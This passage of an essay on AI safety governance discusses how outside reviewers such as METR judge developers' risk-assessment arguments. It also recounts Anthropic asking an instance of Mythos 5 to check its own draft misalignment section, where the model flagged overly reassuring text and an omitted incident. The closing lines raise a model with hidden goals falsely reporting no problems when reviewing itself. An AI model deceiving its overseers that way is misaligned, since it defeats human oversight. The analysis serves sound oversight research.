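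The main difficulty is deciding what counts as an adequate risk assessment. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of a good assessment may differ greatly from another's, and thinks outside bodies should ultimately judge whether the arguments are adequate. Such a body would face cases like the February report, where METR's reviewers thought the argument was inadequate but the conclusion was right. A strict rule would have kept the model in the high class until Anthropic repaired the argument, even though the reviewers believed the model was safe.

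The model's performance after release was part of what reassured METR. That evidence can inform the next review, but it comes too late for the decision to release. If a scheme accepts weak arguments whenever the conclusion later proves correct, developers have little reason to write strong ones. A regulator could soften a rule against accepting weak arguments by putting the model in a short provisional tier while the developer repairs its argument.

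Reviewers also have to watch for arguments that depend on the system under review. Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal messages and documents and asked it to check whether the draft misalignment section misrepresented or omitted anything. In a 24-minute review, it criticised one part as more reassuring than the full record supported and objected that an important incident had been removed entirely. The Next Web reports that Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair and published them. The criticisms were useful because people could check them against the record. A finding of no problems would have been much weaker evidence, since a model with hidden goals would have every reason to give the same answer.
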